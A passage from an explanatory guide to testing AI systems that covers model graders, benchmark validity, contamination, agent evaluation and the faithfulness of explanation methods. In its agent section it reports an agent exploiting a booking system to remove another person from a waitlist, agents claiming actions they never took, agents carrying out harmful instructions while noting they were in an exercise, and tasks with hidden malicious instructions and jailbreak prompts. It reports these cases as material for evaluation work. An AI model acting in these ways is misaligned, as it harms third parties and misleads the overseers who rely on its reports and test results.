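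The known outcome must also still be correct after the alteration. A loan applicant whose income is 1% higher will almost certainly repay or default just as before, so the tester can keep the original outcome. But if a person reworks every sentence of a chatbot's essay, "AI-written" may no longer be the correct label, so a detector that changes its answer may not have made a mistake.

The most informative alterations are those that users will encounter. For the sepsis model, a tester could delete the blood count from the records, since laboratories are sometimes slow. Epic advises users to disregard early scores without a blood count, which suggests that the model would be less accurate. "Robust" on its own is as vague as "98% accurate". A tester could check a more specific claim, such as that accuracy falls by no more than two percentage points when 5% of the letters in each essay are replaced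 at random.

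## Testing the open-ended output of language models and agents

A tester can check each of a text detector's verdicts against a label, but a chatbot's answers often have no single correct version to compare against. If a traveller asks an airline's chatbot what she needs to enter a country, hundreds of different answers could be correct, because the wording, order and level of detail all vary. An answer could also leave out one requirement or add one that doesn't exist. The tester therefore needs a rule for marking each answer before calculating a pass rate, and any errors in that rule carry over into the result.

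### Comparing an answer with a reference

The simplest rule is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the reference answer. It takes little computation, gives the same result every time and works well for multiple-choice questions. However, if the reference is "B" and a model writes "The answer is B", the answer is marked wrong unless the tester's software extracts the letter. A test of medical knowledge can then partly measure how well the model follows formatting instructions.

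Word-overlap metrics give an answer partial credit when it shares some of its wording with a reference answer. The ROUGE family mainly measures how much of the reference's wording appears in the answer, and BLEU measures how much of the answer's wording appears in the reference.

| Chatbot's answer | Correct? | Reference words it contains |
|---|---|---|
| "You need no visa and your passport must be valid for six months." | No | 12 of 13 (92%) |
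| "Entry requires a visa and at least half a year left on the passport." | Yes | 4 of 13 (31%) |

The wrong answer scores three times as high as the correct one. Semantic similarity metrics partly solve this by converting each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measuring how close the lists are. They can match "half a year" with "six months", but they may still score two sentences as very similar when they differ only by a "no".

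### Splitting an answer into statements

A more informative method is to break the answer into separate factual statements and check each one. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes how the testing firm did this for the search assistant on Singapore Airlines' website. A language model split each of the assistant's answers, and the matching reference answer, into statements. A second step, also using a language model, compared the two lists to calculate:

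precision = statements in the answer that the reference supports / all statements in the answer

completeness = statements in the reference that the answer contains / all statements in the reference

Resaro combined precision and completeness, which is another name for recall, into an F1 score. Suppose the reference lists a visa, a valid passport, a return ticket and proof of funds as entry requirements. The chatbot mentions the first three and adds that the visa costs $50 and takes three days. Its precision is 3/5, or 60%, its completeness is 3/4, or 75%, and its F1 is 0.67.

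If the visa does cost $50, the chatbot's precision score falls for a true statement that the reference omits. The formulas also give every statement equal weight, so omitting the visa lowers the score by the same amount as omitting the proof of funds. Resaro lists weighting by importance as future work. It used 2,800 questions, about two-thirds of them synthetic and the rest reworded or misspelt versions of the airline's own test questions. It published the method but not the scores.

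The assistant searches the airline's documents before answering, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. Resaro therefore also checked whether the retrieved documents supported each statement, and whether the search had returned irrelevant documents or missed necessary ones. These checks help to locate a fault. The model probably made up a false statement if no retrieved document supports it. Otherwise, the airline needs to correct the document or the search.

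Testers need to define "supported" carefully. The AI Verify Foundation warns that some metrics count the statements the documents confirm, while others count those the documents don't contradict. If the documents confirm seven of an answer's ten statements, contradict one and don't mention the other two, the answer scores 70% under the first definition and 90% under the second.

### Human reviewers and model graders

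Human experts can recognise a paraphrase and notice a dangerous omission, so testers usually check other methods against expert judgement. Because experts are slow and expensive, many testers use a model grader, a language model that receives the question, the answer and marking instructions, and returns a verdict.

IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends fixed rules for objective criteria and describes model graders as more suitable for open-ended answers. It also warns that these graders can give different verdicts on different runs, score longer answers higher and share the blind spots of the system they are marking. A grader from the same model family as the system may be biased towards it, although a partner at PwC, which tests AI systems for clients,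 wrote in the AI Verify Foundation's report that the firm had not seen this in its work.

One way to check a grader is to have people mark a sample of the same answers. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, compares GPT-4o's verdicts with human labels on 3,000 answers. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

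A score of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-4o averaged 0.64, which rose to 0.67 when the researchers gave partial credit for near misses, such as "ambiguous" instead of "unsafe". They took the rise as a sign that many disagreements were over borderline cases. That may be true, but most of the gap to perfect agreement remained.

### Correcting a pass rate for grader errors

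Suppose a grader approves 98% of good answers but also 40% of bad ones, and reports that a chatbot passed 80% of the time. Let g be the real share of good answers. The approved answers consist of 98% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones, so:

0.80 = 0.98 × g + 0.40 × (1 − g)

Solving for g gives (0.80 − 0.40) / (0.98 − 0.40), or about 69%. The general correction is:

real pass rate = (reported pass rate − approval rate for bad answers) / (approval rate for good answers − approval rate for bad answers)

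Of 1,000 answers, 690 are good. The grader approves 676 of the good answers and 124 of the bad ones, a pass rate of 80%. That is 11 points too high, even though the grader agrees with a perfect human reviewer on 86% of the answers.

The grader also makes systems look more alike than they are. A chatbot with no good answers would score 40% and a perfect one 98%, so a real improvement of ten percentage points raises the score by about six.

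The corrected figure is only as reliable as the two approval rates. If human reviewers found 50 bad answers and the grader had approved 20 of them, its approval rate for bad answers would be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 54%. The corrected pass rate could then be between 59% and 74%, before allowing for other sources of error. Bad answers are often scarce, so testers may need to look for extra ones to check. They should also measure the approval rates again for each new system and language, because a grader that is good at spotting invented visa rules may be poor at spotting unsafe medical advice.

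### The multilingual joint test

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on a test of this kind by government AI safety institutes and similar bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They wanted to know whether language models' safeguards work outside English, and whether a model grader can assess this.

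The test started with 699 English prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). Translators and native speakers produced versions in nine other languages, though they covered only part of the set in some languages. Singapore's institute ran the prompts on two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and had a third, unrelated model grade the answers. Reviewers at the institutes then marked the same answers as acceptable or unacceptable.

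The grader and the reviewers disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French, 6.7% in Korean, and 5% or less in the remaining languages. The amount of training text available can't fully explain these differences, since Japanese has far more than Kiswahili but had more disagreement. Some of the differences also came from the prompts. Jailbreaking caused the most disagreement in every non-English language where the institutes tested it, but it wasn't in the Cantonese set.

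The most common cause was answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway, which the grader often accepted. In one example, a user asks whether he can run a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model explained what the test would need and advised the user to consult a lawyer. The grader rated the answer acceptable because it was factual and included a warning, while the human reviewer thought its tone and detail encouraged the user. A reasonable person could side with the grader. Vij and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again, and that most languages had few reviewers.

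The error in a pass rate can't be calculated from the disagreement rate alone. The grader's Japanese pass rate was 18.9 points too high if every disagreement was a bad answer that it approved, but correct if half were good answers that it rejected, because the errors would cancel out. The institutes' explanation suggests that the grader was mostly too lenient. According to the human reviewers, the share of acceptable answers in every language was within about 10 to 15 points of the English figure. A tester who relied on the grader alone could easily have missed a gap of that size in Japanese.

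The institutes concluded that a model grader is a useful baseline but still needs human oversight. They suggested trying different graders and instructions, and automatically sending borderline answers to people. A checklist in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes human evaluation of at least a sample in each language.

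### Construct validity

Even with perfect marking, a test can measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. A set of school arithmetic problems measures the ability to solve such problems, but a company may present the score as evidence of "reasoning", which is a much broader claim.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well researchers deal with this problem. The review started with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for papers on language-model benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method) left 2,189. GPT-4o mini screened these and kept 522. From those, 29 experts selected 445 and answered a standard list of questions about each.

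Almost all of the papers had a weakness in at least one area. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested ideas, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 43% took at least some questions from existing benchmarks. Exact match was the most common metric, used at least in part by about 81% of the benchmarks, compared with 17% for model graders and 13% for human ratings. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, so in most papers a small gap between two models could be due to chance.

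Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. One is to define the quality being tested precisely, say what the definition excludes and measure the quality's parts separately. Another is to keep unrelated skills out of the score. For example, if a task requires answers in a strict format, the tester can measure formatting separately or let the model try again after a formatting mistake. A third is to choose questions that represent the whole range of the task. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score therefore reveals little about how it would handle awkward numbers. Bean and colleagues also advise researchers who reuse an old dataset to explain what they changed and compare the results on both versions.

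The percentages are approximate. Two experts reviewed each paper in a sample of 46, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.52. The screening model also made mistakes, with an F1 of 84% on a sample of 50 papers. The review covers published research benchmarks, so its figures may not apply to the tests companies design for their own products.

### Contamination

Contamination occurs when test questions appear in a model's training data. The model may then recall an answer instead of working it out, and its score will overstate how well it would do on new questions. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 300 of 1,000 questions and can solve 70% of the others. It will answer 790 correctly and score 79%, but it would score 70% on new questions.

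A bank that trains a credit model can compare its training and test files and remove any overlap. Outside testers usually can't search the vast amounts of text used to train a language model, much of which comes from the public web. Many benchmark questions are online, often with their answers, so the model may have been trained on them. Bean and colleagues note that reusing old benchmarks and exams raises this risk, and recommend writing new questions where possible.

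A tester can look for contamination by changing the names and numbers in old questions, or by writing new questions of the same kind. A large drop in the score suggests memorisation, but the new questions might be harder. To check, the tester can give both sets to people who haven't seen either, or to a model trained before the old questions were published.

Keeping the questions secret prevents most contamination, but it conflicts with having a standardised test that anyone can repeat. The safety institutes put their multilingual prompts in a public repository for others to use. Developers of later models may now collect those prompts with other web data, and a model trained on them could learn to refuse those requests without becoming safer in general. One compromise is to publish the procedure and some sample questions, but keep the other questions private and replace them regularly.

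### Testing the application instead of the model

Most public benchmarks test a model, but customers use an application, which combines a model with instructions, documents, filters and other software. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), gives the example of false information. A general-purpose model might invent a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot built on it might invent a refund policy and leave the shop to pay the refund. A high score on a history benchmark would give the shop little assurance against that error.

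In February 2025, the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot to learn how companies could test applications. The pilot paired 17 organisations, including banks, hospitals and an airport, with 16 specialist testing firms. Each application had to be in use or intended for use, and an outside firm had to test the whole application. The organisers did not ask to see the results, so the pilot provides evidence about testing methods but not about how well the applications worked.

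Participants used standard benchmarks for only five of the 17 applications, mainly to check for general problems such as offensive content. No public benchmark contains questions about a particular bank's internal rules. Testers more often wrote questions for the specific application, simulated unusual users or deliberately tried to make the system misbehave (red teaming). Thirteen participants had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. Testers most often used model graders and human reviewers to mark outputs, and often had the reviewers check the graders.

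At Changi General Hospital, an application summarised medical reports and used medical guidelines to recommend when each patient should have a follow-up examination. The obvious test was to compare its final output with key facts and a recommendation prepared by a medical expert, using a model grader to score the summary. The testing firm, SoftServe, added two checks inside the application. It compared the facts that the language model had extracted from the reports with the expert's list. It then put the extracted facts through the guidelines' decision tree, a fixed series of yes/no questions, and compared the result with the application's recommendation. Both checks used ordinary Python scripts instead of a model grader.

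To see what this adds, suppose the guideline calls for an earlier follow-up if a patient has three or more polyps.

| Extracted number of polyps | Recommendation | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Does not follow from the number | The application misapplied the guideline |
| Wrong | Follows from the wrong number | The model misread the report |
| Wrong | Correct by luck | The model misread the report, but the final recommendation hides it |

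If a report describes five polyps and the model extracts four, the recommendation will still be correct. The model would pass a test that checks only the recommendation, but missing one polyp could change the follow-up date of a patient who has three. The hospital had historical records for the test, but people had to label them with the correct facts, which is a large part of the cost of this approach.

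Most of the pilot's tests were small, typically using a few hundred test cases. IMDA's January 2026 guide suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. This is enough to find common faults, but a chatbot that answers 50 out of 50 prompts correctly could still have an error rate of about 7%.

For rare faults, the pilot's report contains a mistake. An article in it by a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI says that catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time, with 99.99% confidence, takes about 10,000 prompts, and IMDA's guide repeats the figure. The required number is:

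n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − failure rate)

With these values, n is about 92,000. A tester who used 10,000 random prompts would have only a 63% chance of seeing the failure. This strengthens the article's argument that testers should search for rare failures deliberately instead of relying on random prompts.

### Why testers check an agent's steps

An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as sending emails, changing files or making payments, to complete a task. It can reach the requested outcome in an unacceptable way. In a recent case in Australia, a user asked an agent to book a gym class. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. A test that checked only whether the user had a booking could have recorded a success.

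In October 2026, IMDA released a guide to testing agents, the Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability. It has four steps: identifying the risks, designing the tests, analysing the results and activity logs, and continuing to monitor and retest (AsiaOne, *'No single safeguard is sufficient'*, 2026). Besides the outcome, testers should examine which tools the agent used, what information it accessed, what decisions it made and whether it stayed within its permissions (Chee, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, 2026). They should also check for erroneous or unauthorised actions and whether the safeguards worked (Chee, 2026).

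Testers can check an agent's steps without always requiring a particular sequence. The order matters if, for example, a bank insists that an agent verify a customer's identity before changing an address. But an agent could find and correct a spreadsheet error in many ways, and a tester who demanded one sequence would fail good solutions. For such tasks, Singapore AISI recommends checking milestones and the final state, such as whether the file now contains the right figure. It also recommends comparing what the agent did with what it said it did, because an agent may report a refund that it never made.

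Grading a long series of actions is harder than grading a single answer. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later joint test by the same group of institutes. Two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools so that nobody could be harmed. Some tasks were openly malicious, some contained hidden malicious instructions, and some were innocent but easy to carry out unsafely. Human reviewers and two model graders judged the full record of each attempt, including the agent's stated reasoning and tool use.

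One grader disagreed with the human reviewers in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. The graders were usually too lenient, although both were stricter than the reviewers in Mandarin. In one task, the user wanted to move money from stolen accounts to a personal account, and the graders classified the request as harmless. In others, an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question. The reviewers failed it because it had already carried out part of the task, but some graders passed it because it hadn't finished.

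A lenient grader distorts the result more when most attempts are bad. Human reviewers judged that the weaker agent passed only about 23% of the tasks on average. The grader from the earlier example, which approves 98% of good attempts and 40% of bad ones, would have produced a pass rate of 53%.

The pass rates also have a problem with construct validity. In some of the innocent tasks, an agent failed if it couldn't use the tools properly, even if it did nothing unsafe. Such failures affected about 30% of innocent tasks in English. A low pass rate could therefore mean that an agent was dangerous, incompetent or both, and an agent could raise its score by getting better at using tools without becoming safer. The tests were also simulated, and some agents wrote that they were in an exercise while carrying out harmful instructions, so they may behave differently with real accounts.

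Testers can avoid some errors by using scripts for the objective parts of grading. A script can compare the files an agent opened with those it had permission to open, or check that a payment went to the right account. Human reviewers then have more time for questions that a script can't settle, such as whether an agent should have sent a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name.

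## Testing explanations of a model's predictions

A correct prediction can come with a wrong explanation. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan applicant, and the bank's software lists the size of the loan as the main reason. If the model relied on her postcode instead, she may ask for a smaller loan and be rejected again, and the bank may never notice that its model bases decisions on where people live.

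Explanations are easy to produce, because free software can generate one for almost any model. AI Verify's explainability test generates explanations but does not check them. Testing an explanation means checking its faithfulness, or how closely it matches what actually produced the output. This is hard because testers don't know how much each input really contributed to a complex model's prediction, so they have nothing to compare the explanation with. According to *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for explanation methods, most metrics therefore give only a rough idea of how one method compares with another and do not measure a method's absolute quality.

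The tests below are for attributions. Explanations that a language model writes about its own answers need different ones.

### How SHAP divides up a prediction

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which takes the difference between a model's prediction for one person and its average prediction, and divides that difference among the model's input features. The rule for dividing it comes from game theory, where it is used to share a team's winnings among its players.

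Suppose a model predicts the risk of default from income and loan size. The applicant has a good income but wants a large loan.

| Features known | Predicted risk of default |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 |
| Income only | 0.10 |
| Loan size only | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.30 |

The effect of income depends on whether it enters the calculation before or after loan size. If income comes first, it lowers the risk from 0.20 to 0.10, a change of −0.10. If it comes second, it lowers the risk from 0.50 to 0.30, a change of −0.20. Its Shapley value is the average of the two changes, −0.15. Loan size adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is +0.25. The starting risk plus the two Shapley values equals the prediction: 0.20 − 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.30.

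The general formula for feature i is:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, S is a set of features that doesn't include i, and v(S) is the prediction when only the features in S are known. The sum runs over every possible S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. In the loan example, it is one half for each set. Eight features require 256 different predictions and 30 features require more than a billion, so programs such as Kernel SHAP estimate the values from a sample of them.

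Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive feature contributions with three properties. The contributions add up to the prediction, and a missing feature gets zero. If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much in every combination of features, that feature's contribution does not fall. The proof assumes that v(S), the model's expected output when only the features in S are known, is given. Most of the practical trouble with SHAP comes from calculating v(S).

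### Missing and correlated features

Few models can make a prediction with the income left blank, so Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average prediction over cases that share the known values. This is difficult to calculate, so software often treats the features as independent. To find the prediction for "loan size only", it keeps the applicant's loan size, fills in incomes drawn at random from other people and averages the model's predictions.

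In real data, incomes and loan sizes tend to rise together, so filling in values at random creates applicants who earn 15,000 a year and want to borrow 900,000. The model was not trained on anyone like that, and its predictions for them may be nonsense, but those predictions still count towards the attribution.

Taking the correlation into account avoids the impossible applicants but causes another problem. Suppose a model uses only income. It gives low earners a risk of 0.30 and high earners 0.10, there are equal numbers of each, and low earners always ask for small loans while high earners ask for large ones. The attributions for a low earner are:

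| Method | Income | Loan size |
|---|---|---|
| Treat features as independent | +0.10 | 0 |
| Account for the correlation | +0.05 | +0.05 |

The model ignores loan size, but the second method gives it half of the credit for the prediction because a small loan implies a low income. Gender could likewise appear in a feature chart like the one in AI Verify's sample report even if the model never used it. The first method would give gender zero credit even if another input were acting as a proxy for it. A tester needs to know which method the software used before interpreting the chart.

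The choice between the two versions doesn't always matter much. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, compared them on tree-based models and found almost no difference on real datasets. They did find large distortions when they applied partial dependence, a related method that also fills in values at random, to simulated data with a correlation of 0.85. The partial dependence curves reproduced a random forest's predictions well (an R² of 0.91, where 1 is perfect) but a neural network's poorly (0.54). They suspect that neural networks give more extreme outputs for unrealistic inputs, but they didn't test this.

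### Removing the highest-ranked features

The most common test of an attribution is to remove the features it ranks highest. Starting with the top feature, the tester replaces one feature after another with a neutral value, such as the average, and records how much the model's score falls. If the ranking is faithful, the score should fall faster than it does when the tester removes features at random.

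Two variants of this test need only a list of important features:

comprehensiveness = score with all features − score without the listed features

sufficiency = score with all features − score with only the listed features

A good list has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, but one list can score better than another on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency. Suppose a model starts from a risk of 0.10. It adds 0.60 if at least one of two databases shows missed payments and 0.20 if the loan is large. An applicant has a large loan and missed payments in both databases, so her predicted risk is 0.90.

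| Feature listed as the reason | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments in the first database | 0.90 − 0.90 = 0 | 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 |
| Loan size | 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 |

Loan size does better on comprehensiveness, because the second database compensates when the tester removes the first, but the missed payments do better on sufficiency, because they affect the model's score far more. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that any two of the three tests, comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in score that the attributions predict and the actual change when the tester alters the input.

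*Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of explanation methods in removal tests is also highly sensitive to the value that replaces a removed feature. An applicant's income, for example, could reasonably be replaced with zero, the average income or a random person's income, but each can produce an unrealistic applicant. The score may then change because the input is unrealistic rather than because income was important.

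One answer is to remove the features from the training data as well, train a new model and measure how much performance falls. The altered inputs then resemble the data the model was trained on. But the tester is studying a different model from the one in use, and the new model can learn to rely on the second database instead. A survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), reports that this test and most of those that need less computation also rank explanation methods differently depending on whether the tester removes the most or the least important features first.

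Some explanation methods have a built-in advantage on certain tests. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, compared three methods on 32 datasets and three types of model: Kernel SHAP; LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the predictions for slightly altered copies of a case; and feature ablation, which replaces each feature in turn and records the change in the output. One of their metrics also altered features and checked whether the output changed in line with the attributions, on a scale from −1 to 1. Feature ablation often scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on this metric. Pereira and colleagues attribute this to the method and the metric working in much the same way, so the high scores are weak evidence that ablation gives better explanations. On a test that removed features in order of importance,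 the three methods were almost level, averaging 0.52, 0.53 and 0.52 in one typical group of results.

### Stability under small changes

Two nearly identical applicants should usually get nearly identical explanations. To test this, Pereira and colleagues made 20 slightly altered copies of each case, explained every copy with LIME and Kernel SHAP, and measured how much the explanations differed from the original's. They sorted the results into 20 groups, according to the models' performance and whether all the models had got the case right or wrong. LIME was more stable on average than Kernel SHAP in all 20 groups, but Kernel SHAP beat LIME in 19 of them on the metric that compares attributions with changes in the output.

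A stable explanation can still be wrong. A program that gave "income" as the explanation for every prediction would be perfectly stable. A faithful explanation sometimes has to change abruptly, for example when a decision tree applies one rule to incomes below 50,000 and another to incomes above it.

Some of Kernel SHAP's instability may also be sampling noise, because Pereira and colleagues estimated each explanation from only 200 random samples, while the datasets averaged about 93 features. A tester can measure this noise by explaining the same unaltered case several times. The study's exact figures also need some caution. For the best-performing models, on cases that all the models got right, LIME's largest change averaged 0.344 and its average change 0.374. A maximum can't be smaller than the average of the same numbers, so the two metrics must have used different copies or different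 scales.

### Randomising the model's weights

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights. Replacing the weights with random numbers erases that learning, so an explanation that depended on it should change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used this idea to test saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to the prediction. They randomised an image classifier's weights layer by layer, starting nearest the output, and compared the maps before and after. They repeated the test on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

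The plain gradient, which measures how much the score responds to a tiny change in each pixel, passed the test, as did GradCAM, which produces a coarser map from a late layer of the network. Both methods' maps changed substantially when the weights were randomised. Maps from guided backpropagation, a modified gradient that discards negative values, and from its combination with GradCAM barely changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without using a trained model.

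For other methods, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. With integrated gradients, a viewer could still make out a bird after several parts of the network had been randomised, and so could easily have trusted the map. But when the researchers took into account whether each pixel supported or opposed the prediction, the correlation with the original map dropped to zero almost immediately.

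Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels on the training images and trained networks to memorise them. These networks got more than 95% of the training images right but did no better than guessing on new ones. The guided backpropagation maps still highlighted most of the digit.

Later researchers disputed what a failure means. If a picture contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to its outline, so similar maps don't prove that the method ignores the model. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the correct answer. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both passed these tests. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that the result depends on how the tester randomises the weights.

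Passing the test is, on its own, weak evidence that an explanation method works. Software that printed new random numbers every time would also pass, because its output would change when the weights did. The test is useful for rejecting methods, provided the images allow a trained model and a random one to produce different maps.

### Agreement between explanation methods

Testers who can't check an explanation against the truth can still compare it with another explanation. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation software at work. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They also proposed six ways to measure this disagreement.

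Suppose two methods explain why a model gave an applicant a high risk. A plus sign means that the feature raised the risk.

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loan size (+) | Loan size (+) |
| 2 | Income (−) | Age (−) |
| 3 | Age (+) | Income (−) |

- Feature agreement is the share of top features that both methods list: 3 of 3, or 100%.
- Sign agreement also requires the same sign: 2 of 3, or 67%.
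- Rank agreement requires the same position: 1 of 3, or 33%.
- Signed rank agreement requires both: also 33%.
- Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order: 2 of 3, or 67%.
- Rank correlation compares the whole orderings on a scale from −1 to 1: 0.5.

Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. The methods agreed poorly on the news articles, where most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the 11 most important words. For photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely when they scored large patches of the image, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Two gradient methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

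Chance accounts for some of the agreement. The data on defendants had seven features, and the researchers compared the top five. Two methods that each picked five features at random would share 71% of them on average, and always at least 60%. A feature agreement of 75% on that dataset would therefore be only slightly better than chance.

In a second study, about 25 researchers and data scientists compared pairs of explanations of the same prediction. In 86% of the responses, they relied on an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve the disagreement. They chose Kernel SHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it. Krishna and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that explanations can be made deliberately misleading.

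Two explanations can disagree without either being wrong, because they can measure different things. A gradient measures how much the prediction would respond to a small change in income, while SHAP measures how much this person's income moved the prediction away from the model's average. For someone with an average income, the gradient can be large and the SHAP value zero. This may explain part of the pattern that Krishna and colleagues found. Plain gradients agreed with smoothed gradients, and two methods that multiply gradients by the input's value agreed with each other, but the first pair disagreed with the second.

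*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This would reduce some of the confusion for users, but the methods could still agree on a wrong answer, as in back-to-back testing.

### Whether people predict the model better

If an explanation conveys how a model works, it should help people predict what the model will do. In the standard experiment, participants guess the model's output for new cases. They then study explanations of other cases and guess again, or a separate group sees the explanations from the start. Researchers measure how much the explanations increase the number of correct guesses.

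The tester has to hide the explanations of the test cases from participants. Otherwise, a participant who sees a starting risk of 0.20 and contributions of −0.15 and +0.25 can add them up to get 0.30 without understanding anything about the model. The tester also needs enough guesses to measure the improvement precisely. If two groups make 200 guesses each and get 60% and 70% of them right, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from about 1 to 19 percentage points.

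Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal ran experiments of this kind in 2020, using text and tabular data and five types of explanation. They found clear benefits in very few cases. LIME helped people predict models that used tabular data, and explanations based on similar examples helped when the researchers altered a case and asked participants how the model's answer would change. Participants' ratings of the explanations didn't predict how much they had helped.

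A poor result in a test with people can mean that the explanation was wrong or that they found it hard to use. Selbæk and Hammer avoided this ambiguity by replacing the people with a fixed calculation. They averaged each method's attributions into one curve per feature, added the curves together and checked how well the total reproduced the model's predictions on unseen data. Across 13 real datasets and four types of model, SHAP had an R² of 0.80 and LIME 0.54. When they shuffled the values in SHAP's curves, its R² fell to −0.42, which is worse than always predicting the average.

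LIME scored low partly because it understated the size of each feature's effect. When the researchers rescaled each curve to fit, LIME's score rose to 0.76 and SHAP's to 0.82, so LIME had captured much of the shape of each effect. Because the calculation averages across cases, a method could score well even if its explanation of one applicant's rejection were wrong.

### Whether the tests rank methods consistently

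In the 2026 benchmarks, tests that measure similar things agree to some extent, but no explanation method scores best on all of them. The largest comparison, *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), applied 13 explanation methods and 17 metrics to models that read documents such as forms and receipts.

| Benchmark | Where the tests agreed | Where they conflicted |
|---|---|---|
| Saifullah and colleagues | Five faithfulness metrics ranked the methods similarly | Infidelity and monotonicity agreed with no other faithfulness metric; different methods led on faithfulness and stability |
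| Pereira and colleagues | Average and worst-case stability both mostly favoured LIME over Kernel SHAP | Kernel SHAP usually beat LIME on one faithfulness metric; the removal test barely separated them |
| Selbæk and Hammer | SHAP came first and LIME last, both at reproducing the model and at predicting the real outcome | Some established metrics failed to detect damaged explanations |

Saifullah and colleagues found that occlusion, which hides parts of the input and records the effect, was the most faithful method overall. Occlusion works much like the removal tests used to score it, so it may have had the same advantage as feature ablation. But a method that estimates importance from the model's attention weights, without hiding anything, scored nearly as well, which suggests that the rankings weren't just an artefact of this similarity.

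Infidelity did badly in two of the benchmarks. Saifullah and colleagues got nearly identical scores for most methods, and Selbæk and Hammer found that the score did not get worse when they shuffled an explanation's values. Selbæk and Hammer also found that measures of complexity and sparseness gave better scores to damaged explanations than to intact ones. That is less surprising, since those measures record only how concentrated the attributions are, without comparing them with the model.

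*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends reporting several metrics and where they disagree. This is better than publishing only the most favourable result, but it doesn't help a bank that has to give a customer one explanation. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the tests conflict because "faithful" doesn't specify what the explanation is supposed to show about the model. Comprehensiveness is suitable for testing whether the prediction depended on the listed features, and sufficiency for testing whether those features were enough to produce it.

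They use American credit denials as an example. Lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons, and these must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered. The official guidance accepts several ways of choosing them. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. Suppose the scores are:

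| Factor | Rejected applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 points | 25 | 45 |
| Payment history | 30 points | 45 | 50 |

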